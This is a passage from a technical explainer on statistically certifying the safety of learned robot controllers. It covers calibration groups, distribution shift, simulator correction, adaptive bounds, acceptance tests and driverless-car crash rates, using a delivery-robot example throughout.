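Freezing the groups doesn't help with a group that is missing from the calibration data. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured the effect of missing groups on systems that can decline to answer. They studied detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images, not robots, but these systems resemble the robot's monitor in that each accepts a case only if the case's risk score is below a threshold, and a guarantee limits the error rate among accepted cases.

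In the most controlled experiment, they generated artificial data for six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. They set the threshold with exact binomial bounds, corrected for the number of thresholds considered. Under the guarantee, the error rate could exceed its limit in at most 10% of trials. In one version, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data. In another, the calibration data came from three groups and the test data from the other three.

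| Limit on error rate | Trials over the limit, same groups | Trials over the limit, new groups | New groups, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

With new groups, the same procedure went over the limit in up to 30% of trials. The mathematics of the bound was correct, but the new cases were not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

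The last column shows a possible repair, in which Zhou and Wang calculated a separate threshold for each calibration group and applied the strictest one to every group. This brought failures back below 10%, but claim coverage at the 10% limit fell from 62% to 2%. Coverage fell because each threshold was based on a single group's smaller sample, and the hardest group's threshold then applied to all the others. The repair also has no guarantee for new groups, because a new group could be harder than any in the calibration data.

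Results on the real data were more mixed. For images from unfamiliar generators, failures rose from 0% to at most 6% at the two lower limits reported, still within the allowed 10%. For sounds from unfamiliar machines, failures rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% with three of the four scoring methods, at a very lenient error limit of 40%.

The failures came from identifiable groups. With one scoring method, 63% of trials exceeded the limit when the test set included valves, the hardest type of machine, and none did when it excluded them. An average over trials therefore understates the danger for someone who owns valves.

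A system that can recognise the group can avoid a collapse in claim coverage. The delivery robot can detect whether it is dark, so it can use a strict threshold at night and a looser one by day. When Singh and colleagues gave each robot-arm task its own threshold, claim coverage fell by only 6 percentage points. The strictest threshold has to apply everywhere only when the system can't identify the group or the group is new.

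### When the policy chooses its own group

Grouping deliveries by lighting doesn't depend on what the robot does, but some other groupings do. Suppose the robot takes a second scan whenever its first distance estimate looks uncertain, and the developers report separate figures for deliveries with one scan and with two. The rule for taking a second scan determines which deliveries are in each group, so if that rule uses a threshold from the calibration data, the groups depend on the calibration data too.

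As an extreme example, suppose a delivery counts as "hard" when its error exceeds the 40-centimetre bound. Miscoverage among hard deliveries is then 100%, even though it averages 5% overall. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* uses essentially this construction to prove that a guarantee for fixed groups need not carry over to groups that the calibration data help to define. The effect can be much smaller. On one dataset of speech and video, reusing a calibrated threshold to decide when to stop gathering information raised overall miscoverage only from 9.9% to 11.2%. In an artificial test designed to make the problem worse, it reached 55%.

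The paper offers two repairs. In the first, the system decides whether to gather more information without using any calibrated threshold. The robot, for example, might take a second scan whenever two parts of the network disagree. The developers run every calibration case through the same procedure, group the cases by where they end up, and then calibrate each group.

The second repair lets the calibration data influence the rule. The developers list several complete policies in advance, each specifying when to scan again, proceed or decline. They then test every combination of policy and group, correcting for the number of combinations. Afterwards they can choose any policy from the list, but it must decline in any group where it failed the test. It can't take a third scan instead, because that would change which deliveries reach the later groups, making it a different policy from the one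 tested.

Correcting for many groups can greatly reduce the share of cases a system answers. On the speech and video dataset, the system answered 35.0% of cases when each group had its own guarantee and 30.5% when all the guarantees had to hold at once. On a dataset from wearable sensors with less data per group, the share fell from 36.2% to 1.4%.

The robot's cleared deliveries are a group of this kind because the monitor's threshold determines which deliveries belong to it. The false-claim rate is still valid because the developers froze the threshold before collecting the test deliveries. Rates by route or speed need similar care. If version 5 of the policy avoids the riverside path except when every other path is blocked, its riverside deliveries will differ from version 4's, so the old riverside rate won't apply.

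### Choosing groups before the test

The simplest groups come from operating conditions, such as day or night, wet or dry, and crowded or quiet. The developers can write these down before the test, and the robot can usually recognise them before it sets off. Choosing the list still requires judgement about who could be harmed. The heart-recording system in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* had a separate guarantee for each stage of gathering data, but the stages were not the groups that mattered most to patients. When the system gave an answer, it was wrong for about a third of patients with a heart-attack diagnosis, compared with 1.5% of those without one.

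Combining conditions soon produces too many groups. Five yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations, many of them rare. The developers could instead use five overlapping groups, such as "all night deliveries" and "all wet deliveries". Aldirawi and Guo show that calibrating each group separately and combining the prediction sets preserves the guarantee for every group. For the robot's distance errors, this means using the largest margin that applies. If the night margin is 85 centimetres and the wet margin is 60, the robot uses 85 on a wet night. This can be more cautious than necessary, and the guarantee does not cover wet nights as a separate group.

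Bairaktari and colleagues offer a less cautious method for a family of overlapping groups. It fits one formula for the margin, such as a base amount plus additions for darkness and rain. Their theorem limits the gap between miscoverage and its target in every group at once, and this limit tightens as the calibration set grows. But the theorem bounds the gap multiplied by the group's share of all cases, so a rare group gets a much weaker guarantee. With 10,000 calibration cases, a 5% miscoverage level and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone allows a gap of 28 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of cases. The method may do much better in practice, but for a short list of groups, a binomial bound from separate test data gives a more useful certificate.

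Developers will also notice patterns that they didn't plan to look for, and they shouldn't ignore them. Suppose that 4 of the robot's 5 night collisions happened in the rain, although only 30 of the 100 cleared night deliveries did. The observed collision rate on rainy nights is then 4 in 30, or 13%. The developers should record this pattern as a hypothesis, fix the definition of a rainy night, and simulate new deliveries to test it. If 200 new cleared deliveries on rainy nights produce 9 collisions, the rate is 4.5%, with an upper bound of 7.7%. This is close to the original 5% for all nights, so darkness probably matters more than rain.

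As a precaution, the developers can have the monitor start declining deliveries on rainy nights immediately, without waiting for that test. But they can't remove those 30 deliveries from the original test and advertise the remaining 2 collisions in 570, a false-claim rate of 0.35%, because they used the collisions to choose which deliveries to remove.

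## Does the figure still hold where the policy will be used?

Suppose a second university buys the delivery robot. Its campus has cobbled paths and students on scooters, and its robot has new cameras and runs version 4.1 of the software. The developers did not use their test data to choose groups or thresholds, so their bound of 7% on the policy's collision rate is valid for simulated deliveries from the first campus's order log. But the calculation does not establish that bound for the second campus.

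Statisticians call a difference between the test cases and the cases a policy meets in use a *distribution shift*. It can come from a new setting, a simulator that differs from the real machine, a software update, or a change in the controller's actions that leads it into new situations. A confidence bound accounts for an unlucky sample of test cases, but not for distribution shift.

### A new place or a new version

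*RoboSeed* (2026) shows how much the setting alone can matter. A robot policy succeeded in 96.75% of runs on the standard LIBERO tasks. On 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, the same policy succeeded in 80.03% without further training, so failures became about six times as common. Sampling error can't explain a gap that size. The success rate of the policies Yu and colleagues tested fell much further, to 45.1%, so developers can't account for a new setting by subtracting a standard amount.

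If the second campus differed only in its share of night deliveries, the developers could estimate its false-claim rate by reweighting the day and night rates from the first campus. If half of the cleared deliveries were at night, the rate would be 2.6% instead of 1%. The developers can't do this for cobbles or scooters, because no test delivery included them.

A software update can change the robot's behaviour even if the policy stays the same, for example by installing new camera firmware, changing the braking routine or loosening a monitor threshold. Developers can sometimes avoid a full retest by playing recorded sensor data through the old and new versions. If both give identical commands in all of 1,000 randomly chosen deliveries, then at 95% confidence the update affects at most 0.3% of such deliveries and raises the collision rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

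This check stops working once the commands differ, because the updated robot would then have moved somewhere else and seen images that the recording doesn't contain.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A simulator can look realistic and still have the wrong friction. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that developers should validate a simulator with paired simulated and real measurements instead of relying on its visual realism.

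*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) made this comparison for a simulator that is itself a learned network, using four tasks with 20 starting positions each. Policies that did better in the simulator also tended to do better on the real robot, but their simulated scores were slightly too high. Such a simulator can help developers choose between policies, but the violation rate measured in it could be too low.

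Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to correct this kind of bias. Their method, SureSim, simulates many cases, picks some of them at random, and repeats those on the real robot. The estimate is

average simulated score over all cases + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired cases

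Suppose the delivery robot's developers pick 100 of their 1,000 simulated deliveries at random and stage them on real pavements with foam obstacles. The policy collides in 6 of the real runs and 4 of the matching simulated ones, so the correction is 2 percentage points. Adding it to the overall simulated collision rate of 5% gives an estimated real rate of 7%. The real runs alone would give 6%, but these 100 deliveries seem to have been slightly easier than average, because their simulated collision rate was 4% rather than 5%.

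The method saves real trials only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do. Suppose 3 of the 100 deliveries end in a collision both in reality and in the simulator, 3 only in reality and 1 only in the simulator. The differences have a variance of 0.040, compared with 0.056 for the real results, so the simulator helps. If instead 1 delivery ended in a collision in both, 5 only in reality and 3 only in the simulator, the variance of the differences would be 0.080, and the developers would do better to ignore the simulator.

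Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up and place toy kitchen items, scoring each run from 0 to 1 with partial credit for a successful grasp.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
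| General-purpose policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include one difficult starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position would be harder than the others, but not the smaller differences in real performance among the rest. A good correlation can therefore depend on a few obviously hard cases.

More simulation narrows the confidence interval only up to a point. For the first policy, 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones reduced the interval's average width from 0.187 to 0.160. Further simulation would have made little difference, because the remaining uncertainty came mostly from the 60 real objects.

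The guarantee assumes that all cases come from one distribution and that the real ones are a random subset. The experiments only approximated this, because the researchers took the additional simulated objects from online collections and filtered them to resemble the real ones. They also adjusted the simulator's lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. The paired runs can correct for that adjustment, but a figure from simulation alone would be too favorable.

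Savings of 20–25% apply to average task scores, and rates of rare violations are much harder to establish. The real violation rate can exceed the simulated one by as much as the share of cases that go wrong only in reality. By the rule of three, showing that this share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases run both in simulation and in reality, with none going wrong only in reality. The developers would need as many real runs without a simulator.

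### When using a bound changes the errors

Suppose the developers collected the 99 calibration errors used to compute the 40-centimetre bound before the robot had any margin. Once the robot uses the bound as its margin, it brakes earlier and sees obstacles from different distances and angles. Its distance errors are no longer exchangeable with the calibration errors, so the 5% miscoverage guarantee no longer applies. Recalibrating on the new behaviour gives a new margin, which changes the behaviour again.

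People can add to the shift by reacting to the robot. If it gives way sooner, more pedestrians may step out in front of it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous* shift because a change to the controller causes it.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. A vehicle moves along a line and must not cross a boundary on its left. The controller's model has the direction of control backwards, so when the controller tries to move the vehicle right, the vehicle moves left.

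During calibration, the vehicle pushes gently left, drifts right, and never crosses the boundary. The researchers measure the error in predicted speed during these runs and calculate a 90% bound of 1.34. The new controller allows for an error that large by pushing hard to the right, which drives the vehicle over the boundary from every starting point, and the error exceeds the bound in every run. Few real models are wrong in this particular way, but the example proves that a bound that is valid for the old behaviour may not hold when the controller changes.

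This is a problem for the method of Hsu and Tsukamoto described earlier, which calibrates a bound on model error and then builds a controller around it. Their guarantee holds if the calibration runs use the final controller, but developers can't build that controller until they have the bound.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a solution for controllers that use a *barrier function*. This function, h, gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller stays as close as possible to the action that the task calls for, subject to

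predicted rate of change of h ≥ −γh + r × (steepness of h)

The constant γ limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge. The margin r is the largest model error that the controller allows for.

The researchers update the margin in rounds. In each round, they run the current controller, with margin r, and calculate a conformal bound q on its model error. The next margin, r′, must also allow for the effect of changing the controller:

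r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

Here κ limits how much the model error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is easy to calculate. With κ = 0.3, a current margin of 40 and a new bound of 50, the next margin is about 54. The extra 4 units cover the error that raising the margin by 14 might add.

This gives the next controller the stated level of safety, with high confidence over the calibration data. But the guarantee relies on a valid κ, which developers must derive from limits on how sharply the machine's motion and the controller can change. This value grows exponentially with the length of a run, and the proof that the margin converges requires κ to be below 1/3. The method also assumes that starting states keep coming from the same distribution.

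In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the researchers compared this method with two simpler ones, using a target of 90%.

| Method | Runs with model error within the margin | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once and keep the margin | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round, with no allowance for the change | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate with the allowance | 99.8% | 100% |

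Both simpler methods missed the target for model error, but neither had a safety violation. The experiment confirms that the allowance restores the error bound, though it doesn't show that the allowance prevents collisions in practice.

When new runs are easy to collect, a simpler remedy is to test the finished system on runs it produces itself, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* did in its overtaking task. The delivery robot's developers could install the 40-centimetre margin, freeze the software and collect new test deliveries. This measures the changed behaviour directly and doesn't require κ, provided the test also reproduces how people react.

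### Keeping a new policy close to a safe one

Developers sometimes want to replace a safe policy with a faster one without first running the new policy freely. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the safe policy's records to decide how far the new one may depart from it. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

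Suppose the robot can reach a building by the path or by a shortcut across a busy square, and the cap is β = 5.

| Route | Safe policy | New policy | New policy with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 99% | 70% | 93.3% |
| Shortcut | 1% | 30% | 6.7% |

The developers can estimate the capped policy's risk by reweighting the safe policy's deliveries. The capped policy takes the shortcut 6.7 times as often, so each recorded shortcut gets a weight of 6.7, and each delivery by the path gets a weight of 0.94. Suppose that 1,000 recorded deliveries include 10 shortcuts with 2 collisions and 990 deliveries by the path with 9 collisions. The estimated collision rate for the capped policy is then

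(2 × 6.7 + 9 × 0.94) / 1,000 ≈ 2.2%

The method also adds an imaginary collision with the largest possible weight, which raises the estimate to 2.8%. If the developers accept a 3% risk, this cap passes, while β = 10 gives 4.5% and fails. The search starts with the most cautious cap and stops before the first one that fails.

This approach has a clear advantage over estimating the risk from a model of the world. The developers don't know what will happen on the shortcut, but they do know exactly how much more often the new policy would take it. The weakness is that most of the estimated risk comes from two collisions in ten shortcuts. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and it allows for some excess:

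expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here α is the accepted risk and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if the loss is a collision. ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. For a 3% limit, an ε of 5% adds almost 5 percentage points, so developers who need a low violation rate have to show that β is very stable.

The method also requires a safe policy whose risk is known to be acceptable, action probabilities that can be computed for both policies, and a stable distribution of situations. The last condition is difficult for a robot to meet, because each action affects the situations it encounters next. Developers could treat a whole delivery as one action, but they would then have to multiply the probability ratios from every step. If each action were 1.05 times as likely under the new policy as under the safe one, the ratio after 500 steps would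 be about 40 billion.

Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on robot control. In one experiment, an algorithm chose which data to learn from, and the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target on three datasets. In another, a language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of the model's proposals eventually broke the test's rules. The method let the researchers control that rate directly, and a moderate limit slightly improved the results by wasting fewer attempts. Both results are promising, but the experiments used approximate weights, while the theorem assumes exact ones.

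### Adapting while the robot runs

If conditions keep changing, developers can let the bound adjust during operation. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the miscoverage level used at each step:

next level = current level + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ is now a step size. With a 5% target, each failure lowers the level and makes the next bound wider, while each success raises the level slightly. After T steps, the average error rate differs from its target by at most

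(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting level. This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. The reason is that a level below zero gives an infinitely wide bound, which can't fail, so the level can never drift far. Failures and successes must therefore balance out at the target rate.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply this rule to a safety filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* and call the result ACoFi. A network gives each proposed action a safety value, with low values meaning danger. After the action, the filter compares that prediction with an updated value based on the new camera image. If the network has recently overestimated safety, the filter raises the minimum value required for the task policy to act. If a proposed action's value is below that minimum, a learned safe policy takes control.

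They tested ACoFi on a simulated car that drives to goals among obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe value | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 50% target | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, 10% target | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi had far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold while using the safe policy about as much, although both filters kept the car from reaching most of its goals. Unsafe steps here are those on which the *learned* safety value was too low, not collisions, so a hazard that the network fails to recognise doesn't count. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and don't certify the safe policy.

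They also state that, with a target of 10%, at least 90% of the steps under the task policy will meet the safety condition in the long run. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it limits the joint rate (errors as a share of all steps) rather than the false-claim rate (errors as a share of steps under the task policy). In the last row, the task policy controlled only 54% of steps, so a 10% limit over all steps allows errors on up to 19% of the steps it controlled.

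A correct long-run average doesn't guarantee that a bound holds at any particular moment. Suppose the delivery robot uses an adaptive bound with a 5% target failure rate, and 500 of its 10,000 control steps in a day are on road crossings. The bound could fail on every crossing step and nowhere else, and its average failure rate would be exactly 5%. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) points out that a method can meet its target without using the data, by alternating in the right proportion between bounds that include everything and bounds that include nothing.

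The average also takes time to approach its target. With ACoFi's step size of 0.05 and a target and starting level of 20%, the formula allows the average to differ from the target by up to 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 points after 1,000. A larger step size narrows this gap faster but makes the bound fluctuate more.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some of this fluctuation is unavoidable. A perfect 5% bound would fail about 500 times in 10,000 independent steps, but chance alone would often make the count 20 or 30 higher or lower. A rule that keeps the count much closer to 500 must make some bounds too wide or too narrow to offset chance. They show that an algorithm can shrink the gap between the failure rate and 5% in proportion to 1/√T over T steps without losing accuracy at individual steps, beyond the usual loss from having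 to learn from data. Shrinking it any faster makes individual steps less accurate, even when conditions never change.

Adaptive methods are useful for tracking gradual changes, such as a slowly fading camera. But they learn from failures that have already happened, so a developer shouldn't rely on one to prevent the first serious error in a new situation.

### Where there is no data

The second campus has cobbles, and the robot has never driven on any. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, prove a limit on what anyone can guarantee in such a case. They study a *certifier*, a program that checks a fixed sequence of commands before a machine carries it out. The certifier uses a simulator and a few measurements of how the real machine moved in one step to calculate a *tube*, the set of states the machine might be in at each step. It approves the plan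 if the tube avoids every obstacle.

If a plan enters a region without data, the certifier can't have all three of these properties:

- It is *sound*, meaning that its tube contains the path of every system that fits the data.
- It is *informative*, meaning that its tube has a finite width.
- It makes no assumptions about the simulator's error away from the data.

The proof uses two imaginary systems that behave identically everywhere the developers have measured. On one unmeasured patch of cobbles, the first pushes the robot a metre to the left and the second pushes it a metre to the right. Both systems produce the same data, so the certifier must give the same answer for both. A sound tube has to contain both paths and must therefore be at least two metres wide just after the cobbles. The same argument works for any distance, so no finite tube is wide enough for every system that fits the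 data, and the certifier has to decline or make an assumption.

Ruling out a push of a thousand metres is an assumption, even though such a push is physically absurd. Huang and colleagues show that even if the error is limited in size and changes smoothly, a sound tube must still have some minimum width, which depends on the plan. Their own certifier, ForeReach, requires the developer to give a limit on how quickly the simulator's error can change from one state to another. It widens the tube with distance from the data, and does not certify the plan if the tube gets too close to an obstacle or leaves the region where that limit applies.

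ForeReach was compared with *global calibration*, which fits one error bound to all the data and uses it everywhere. On a simple simulated vehicle, global calibration approved every plan that entered a region without data. None of its tubes contained the vehicle's true path, and half of the approved plans were unsafe.

On a more realistic vehicle model, more data made global calibration worse. Its tubes contained 42.2% of the true paths with 25 measurements but 4.5% with 400. The additional measurements came from the region the data already covered, so they narrowed the tubes without adding information about the region the plans would enter.

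ForeReach approved none of these unsupported plans. For plans within the measured region, the share of safe plans it approved rose from 49.0% with 25 measurements to 98.3% with 400. For plans from a learned policy, keeping the number of measurements at 400 but taking them in the regions those plans visited raised the share of safe plans approved from 69.5% to 97.1%.

ForeReach's weak point is the developer's stated limit on how fast the simulator's error can change. Measurements can contradict this limit, but they can't confirm that it holds where nothing was measured. In one test, the error changed about 32 times as fast as the limit allowed, but the measurements didn't reveal this, and ForeReach approved a plan that hit an obstacle.

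The trilemma applies to guarantees for every system that fits the data, whereas a violation rate is a claim about an average. But the rate relies on the assumption that deployed cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. None of the 1,000 test deliveries included cobbles, so the 7% bound would be equally valid if the robot always crashed on them.

### Stating where the figure applies

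A reader can check that assumption only if the developers describe the test conditions. Alongside the 7% bound, the delivery robot's developers might report the following details, which are invented for this example.

| What to state | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Smooth paved paths, day or night, wet or dry, no scooters, at most 500 steps per delivery |
| How the developers chose test cases | 1,000 deliveries drawn at random from the first campus's order log for one year |
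| Simulator or hardware | Simulator only; in 100 paired runs, 6 real collisions and 4 simulated ones |
| Software version | Driving policy version 4, its camera firmware and braking routine, no monitor |
| What voids the figure | A new surface or type of traffic, or any update that changes the robot's commands |

The third row is especially relevant here. The real collision rate estimated from the paired runs is about 7%, and the exact upper bound from the 100 real runs alone is 11.5%. The developers can therefore claim "at most 7%" for the simulator but not for real pavements.

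The conditions that void the figure should be specific enough for someone to notice them. "Significant changes to the environment" leaves too much to judgement, but the second university can check a map for "any route with more than 10 metres of cobbles" before ordering. The robot can detect other conditions itself, such as darkness or a changed software version, and decline deliveries outside the tested range. Changes in how people behave are harder to detect. If pedestrians start walking in front of the robot because they have learned that it always stops, the map, the weather and the software will look the same as they did in the test.

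## When is the evidence enough to deploy?

The second university has the delivery robot's figures and a list of the conditions under which they apply. To decide whether to let the robot onto its paths, the university also needs a limit on acceptable harm and a rule for comparing the evidence with that limit.

### Accept on the bound, not the observed rate

The basic rule is to accept a policy only if the upper confidence bound on its violation rate is below a limit fixed before the test. Comparing the observed rate with the limit is too lenient, because a policy whose true rate equals the limit would pass about half the time. With a 95% upper bound, it would pass at most 5% of the time.

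Suppose the university allows a false-claim rate of up to 2%. The monitor cleared 600 simulated deliveries and 6 ended in a collision, so the upper bound is 1.96% and the monitor passes. A seventh collision would raise the bound to 2.2% and the monitor would fail, even though the observed rate would be only 1.2%. A pass this narrow also depends on the deliveries being independent. If they had been 60 routes driven ten times each, the adjusted bound would have been about 2.5%, above the limit.

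Failing the test doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe. With 7 collisions in 600 deliveries, the 95% lower bound on the false-claim rate is about 0.5%, so the true rate could easily be below 2%. The evidence shows that a policy exceeds the limit only when the lower bound is above it. If the limit falls between the lower and upper bounds, the test is inconclusive, and the sensible response is to run a larger test with a new plan.

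An acceptance rule can therefore accept an unsafe policy or reject a safe one, and the confidence level controls only the first error. The second error can be common. The 299-episode test for a 1% limit passes a policy with a true rate of 0.5% only 22% of the time. At any low limit, a policy half as risky as the limit has about the same chance, √0.05, of passing the shortest zero-violation test at 95% confidence.

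A larger test that allows some violations rejects fewer good policies. In all three tests in the next table, a policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing.

| Episodes | Violations allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 93% |
| About 1,940 | 12 | 82% | Over 99% |

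Developers who expect a failure rate near 0.2% can plan for 773 episodes, but those who expect 0.5% need more than twice as many. Rejecting a policy that would replace something more dangerous also causes harm, so the confidence level need not be 95%. The decision-maker should choose it before seeing the results, by weighing the harm of deploying an unsafe policy against the harm of rejecting a safe one.

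### An acceptance test for a sealed policy

GS and colleagues built CORE-RL for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program. They applied it to policies for three simulated robots, each trained by four methods, and used these steps:

1. Count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal *or* its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100.
2. Run 10,000 independent episodes without added noise and calculate the exact upper bound on the failure rate.
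3. Repeat this with noise added to the policy's observations and actions, at three levels each, which makes nine combinations including the noise-free one.
4. Accept each combination whose bound is at most 5%. The accepted combinations form the range of conditions in which the buyer may use the policy.

A Bonferroni correction makes the nine bounds hold together with 90% confidence.

A policy passes the combined failure measure only if it is both safe and useful. The table shows results for a simulated car without noise. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and the "Lagrangian" versions add a penalty for safety costs during training.

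| Training method | Missed the goal | Over the safety budget | Either failure | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| TRPO | 0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

A buyer who checked only the goal would have accepted PPO and TRPO, and one who checked only safety would have accepted PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian's observed rate was under the limit, but CORE-RL rejected it because its bound was 5.1%.

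That rejection depends on the correction for nine combinations. An ordinary 90% bound for the noise-free test alone would be about 4.9%, so the policy would pass. The correction is right if the buyer wants one statement that covers all nine, but unnecessary if the buyer will only use the policy without noise. This is another choice to make in advance. If the policy had failed at the same rate in a test planned with 20,000 episodes, it would have passed even with the correction.

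Two of the twelve policies passed the noise-free test, but the grid revealed a weakness in one of them, which steers a simple robot to a goal. Its failure rate was 2.9% without noise and 3.0% with the strongest Gaussian noise on its actions, but 68% when its observations were equally noisy. Passing the grid certifies a policy only for the combinations tested, and the three levels are far apart.

The statistics also can't show whether the buyer's limits are sensible. The Lagrangian methods trained with a cost limit of 25, while the acceptance test used 100, so an episode whose cost was almost four times the training limit could count as safe. The combined measure also counts a robot that gives up the same as one that drives through a hazard, so a buyer should look at the separate rates too.

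### From a rate to a number of injuries

Whether 1% or 5% is a sensible limit depends on how often people will use the machine and how bad its violations are:

expected injuries per year = trips per year × violations per trip × injuries per violation

Suppose the second university wants 50 robots, each making 20 deliveries a day for 300 days a year, or 300,000 deliveries a year in total. In the simulated test, the whole system had a collision in 0.8% of deliveries, with an upper bound of 1.4%. If those rates held on the new campus, there would be 2,400 collisions a year, or about 4,200 at the upper bound. If one collision in 100 injured someone, there would be 24 to 42 injuries a year.

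The test provides hardly any evidence for the "one in 100". Even if none of its eight collisions would have caused a serious injury, the upper bound on the share of collisions that do is 31%. Counting serious injuries directly would then give 0 in 1,000 deliveries and an upper bound of 0.3%, which allows up to 900 serious injuries a year over 300,000 deliveries. The true number is probably far lower because the robot is light and slow, but the university should ask for evidence of that too.

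The same evidence can justify a pilot but not a fleet because a pilot involves less exposure. At the 0.3% bound, 1,000 pilot deliveries would cause at most three serious injuries on average, compared with 900 for the fleet. An operator walking beside the robot could reduce the risk further, and the pilot would produce evidence from real deliveries, which a simulator cannot provide.

### 275 million miles without a death

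Driverless cars have gone further down this route than any other learned controller. In 2016, the question was how anyone could gather enough evidence before releasing them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it killed people less often than human drivers did. The human rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting that to 5% gives

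n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Showing that a fleet causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers would take about 275 million miles, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. That distance is enough only if no one dies, so a fleet slightly safer than people would probably fail the test. By a standard approximation, a fleet that is 20% safer than people would need to drive about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

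Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached the first distance. It reported 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. It drove nearly all of them after release, on roads shared with the public.

According to City Journal, Waymo's first 220 million miles included two fatal crashes. In one, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from behind. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a different vehicle then struck the motorcyclist. Waymo was not blamed for either crash, but a rate that counts crashes regardless of fault includes both. With two deaths, a fleet needs about 578 million miles to bring the upper bound on its fatality rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

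The local rate for human drivers is a better comparison for a city taxi than the national death rate. In the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles away from motorways. Waymo had two in 220 million miles, a rate of 0.9 per 100 million, with an upper bound of 2.9. Its observed rate is less than half the human rate, but fatal crashes alone don't yet establish a difference under the acceptance rule. Less severe crashes provide much stronger evidence because there are more of them.

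### Sixty-four crashes

The 2.2 comes from data in an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

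Most of the work in comparing automated vehicles with human drivers went into deciding which crashes to count. A federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers need to report only crashes above a damage threshold, and they often don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

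Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from several companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed 239 that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes, and two more that lacked a usable description. They read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

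That judgement largely determines the result. The study reports the counts needed to calculate Waymo's rate under three definitions over the same 50 million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would, or might, report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
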